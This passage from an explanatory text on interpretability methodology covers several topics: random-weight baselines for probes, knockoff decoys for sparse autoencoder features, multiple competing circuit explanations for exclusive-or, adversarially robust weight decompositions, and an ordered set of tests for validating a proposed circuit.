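Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of the language model BERT with completely random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

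Luck can explain part of such a result. A researcher who tests 100 unrelated directions at the usual 5% level should expect about five to pass, and there are standard statistical corrections for this. But a random network's activations also carry information about its input. If the word "wonderful" changes the activations, a probe may learn to detect it. That correlation is real, so correcting for the number of tests won't remove it, but it isn't evidence of what a network learns in training.

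Méloux and colleagues propose a test that covers both causes:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Randomise the network's weights B times and apply the same method to each random copy.
3. Calculate p = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, p is 1/21, or 0.048, if no copy scores as high as the trained network, and 2/21, or 0.095, if one does. Twenty copies are therefore barely enough for a single test at the 5% level. A simple correction for testing 12 layers would lower the threshold to about 0.004, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 copies.

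Méloux and colleagues used 20 random copies in each of three experiments. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. In the third experiment, probes used the activations of Pythia-160M, another language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random copies, even though the copies kept the trained word embeddings.

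Méloux and colleagues themselves call this comparison with a random network a very low bar. Passing it shows that a finding depends on training, but many wrong accounts of a trained network would pass too. The clock and pizza accounts of modular addition, for example, would both pass easily. A failure shows only that a probe's accuracy isn't evidence that training produced the information. The trained BERT may well still use information about sentiment that a random network would also have passed on.

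### Decoys for the features of a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make the problem of multiple tests worse because they supply so many candidates. If none of the 32,768 entries in a dictionary had anything to do with sentiment, about 1,600 would still correlate with it at the 5% level. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits such false discoveries with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature a decoy. The decoys imitate the correlations among the real features, but the procedure that generates them never uses the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from both sets, and each feature gets a score:

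W = (size of the feature's weight) − (size of its decoy's weight)

A feature with no link of its own to the labels is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by some margin therefore estimates how many win by that margin through luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, the procedure selects every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest margin for which

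(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. The margin was 0.158, and 129 features qualified. By the formula, at most 11 features can have lost to their decoys by that margin.

The guarantee holds only if the decoys are good imitations of the real features. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, although many SAE features are exactly zero on most inputs. The experiment also covers only one task, one model and one random seed.

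The procedure limits false discoveries, not missed ones, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. Of the 512 features, 332 beat their decoys and at most 180 lost. This excess of about 150 suggests that more features carry information about sentiment than the 129 selected. A feature unrelated to sentiment may also be a good feature for something else. Even the selected features only help predict human-written labels, so researchers would still have to intervene on them to learn whether the model uses them.

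### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass every test tried so far. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues looked for such competing explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive-or.

They first ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, but a neuron's activations often fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if any activation of 1 or more counts as "on", but "A and B" if only 2 does. Neurons further on rule out some of these readings, but each circuit still had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total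 of 45,543 across the 85 circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction. They took two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for neurons that could carry out each one:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Interchange interventions tested each match between an algorithm and the network. Each intervention gives part of the network the state it has on another input, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

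Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when the search started from circuits. Training a network to compute several functions at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that richer behaviour rules some out.

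These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A circuit that works may still work with an idle neuron added, and the search would count both versions. Méloux and colleagues also treat the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. The search that started from circuits checked only whether each circuit gave the right output, not how the whole network behaved with that circuit removed. The finding that two different algorithms passed the same causal test without error is harder to dismiss.

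When every candidate explanation fits the data perfectly, researchers use simplicity as a tie-breaker. A two-part code then has no exceptions to list, so only the lengths of the explanations differ. That is enough to reject a circuit that merely adds idle neurons to a smaller one, but it decides much less between real rivals. Naming one neuron out of eight takes 3 bits, so an explanation that needs one neuron fewer starts out eight times as probable under such a code. One clear intervention for which the rivals predict different results could easily outweigh that advantage.

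The ranking can also depend on the language used to describe the explanations. If "not both" counts as a single gate and negated inputs are free, the two algorithms for exclusive-or need three gates each. If every "not" counts as a gate, the first needs four and the second five. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node justifies dismissing an entirely different explanation.

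Researchers who want only prediction and control may not mind having several explanations. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. The comparison holds only for explanations that predict the same result for every possible experiment. Explanations that place a circuit in different neurons will usually predict different results if researchers disable one of those neurons, so researchers can keep testing them. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which researchers must give a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out.

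### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues built a standard of this kind into their method for dividing a network's weights into parts, which they applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each part, or subcomponent, reads one direction in the activations and writes to one direction. A second network predicts which subcomponents the model needs at each token. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, must then leave the output unchanged.

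Removing all the unneeded parts at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would count neither as needed. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so the stricter rule counts both as needed. The rule also excludes a lookup table with a separate component for every training input, because leaving in the components for 50 other inputs would add 50 unrelated contributions and ruin the output. If the rule holds, researchers can combine explanations of single inputs into broader ones, because the parts needed for one input don't interfere with another.

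About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, so there were far too many combinations of removals to try them all. Training therefore sampled some combinations at random and used an adversary to choose others. The adversary is an optimiser that adjusts the removals step by step to do as much damage as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without it, an optimiser could later find removals that made the model worse than random guessing.

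The subcomponents don't add up exactly to the original weights, so each weight matrix W also has a delta component that holds the difference:

Δ = W − (sum of the subcomponents)

If a weight is 0.50 and the subcomponents supply 0.48, the delta component holds the other 0.02. Unlike the error nodes in a circuit diagram, the delta component is treated as unneeded on every input, and the adversary can remove any amount of it. If the model's output depended on anything in it, that would count against the decomposition.

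Without the delta component, the model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72. The model needed about 205 subcomponents per token, or 2% of those in use. With only these, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary did much more damage:

| Steps taken by the adversary | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
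| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8. A persistent adversary can therefore do far more harm than replacing the predictions with uniform guesses would, so the requirement is not met if taken strictly.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete success shouldn't be expected. The interference from inactive circuits mostly cancels out, but an adversary can prevent this by removing just the circuits that push in one direction. The same build-up of small errors weakens compact proofs. The researchers make the adversary use the same removals on a whole batch of texts, to keep it from exploiting accidents of a single input. The results in the table already include this restriction, so such accidents probably don't explain all of the damage. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make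 the decomposition considerably more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

The comparison with transcoders is mixed. With each method's usual training, the subcomponents gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. This lead disappeared when the researchers also trained the transcoders to preserve the model's output. Under the test procedure they were trained for, the best of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the subcomponents. But the subcomponents did about equally well whether tested on clean inputs or with accumulated errors, while the transcoders failed badly under any procedure other than the one they were trained for.

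The subcomponents also split less than transcoder entries as the decomposition grew. When the number of available subcomponents increased eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every entry they had. In one comparison, 57% of the entries in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7% for the subcomponents.

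Even so, the method returns different parts from different random starts. The best-matching directions between runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Agreement between runs wouldn't prove faithfulness either, because a method that imposes the wrong form could return the same wrong parts every time.

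### An order of tests for one circuit

Suppose a researcher proposes that a circuit of three attention heads and 40 neurons determines whether a language model writes "is" or "are" by copying the subject's number (singular or plural). Run by itself, the circuit gives the same verb as the model on 98% of 500 ordinary prompts. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, and to write down before each one which results would count against the circuit.

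1. Try prompts on which a rival rule disagrees. "The key to the cabinets" separates copying the number of the subject from copying that of the nearest noun. Suppose the model is right on 170 of 200 such prompts. A circuit that is right on all 200 agrees with the model on only 85% and misses whatever causes the 30 mistakes. A circuit that makes most of the same mistakes has passed a much harder test than the original one.
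2. Patch the signal for the subject's number from a plural prompt into a singular one. "Is" should become "are", and other predictions should hardly change. Patch the components of the signal separately too, and check that the activations stay within their usual range, in case a dormant pathway produces the effect.
3. Ablate everything outside the circuit in several ways and report every score. If the scores run from 50% to 100%, find the part responsible, and either add it to the circuit or state that the circuit takes it for granted.
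4. Run the same search on 99 copies of the model with random weights. If no copy yields a circuit of this size that matches its own network as well, p is 0.01. If 20 copies do, p is 0.21, and the 98% is poor evidence that the search found anything the model learned.
5. Repeat the search from other starting points. If a second circuit passes the same tests, disable a head that only one of the two contains. If the model still works, disable both circuits together, because the model may contain both.
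6. Let an adversary look for outside parts whose removal breaks the behaviour. If one set of removals breaks many prompts, the circuit probably lacks a mechanism. If every prompt needs its own carefully chosen set, interference is a likelier cause.

If two circuits remain, the researcher can compare their description lengths and report the difference in bits. The researcher can also continue working with a circuit that fails a test. After the first test, for example, they could keep the circuit as an explanation of the 170 prompts and look for a second mechanism behind the other 30. The enlarged circuit would then need to be tested on new prompts, because the researcher used the old ones to develop it.
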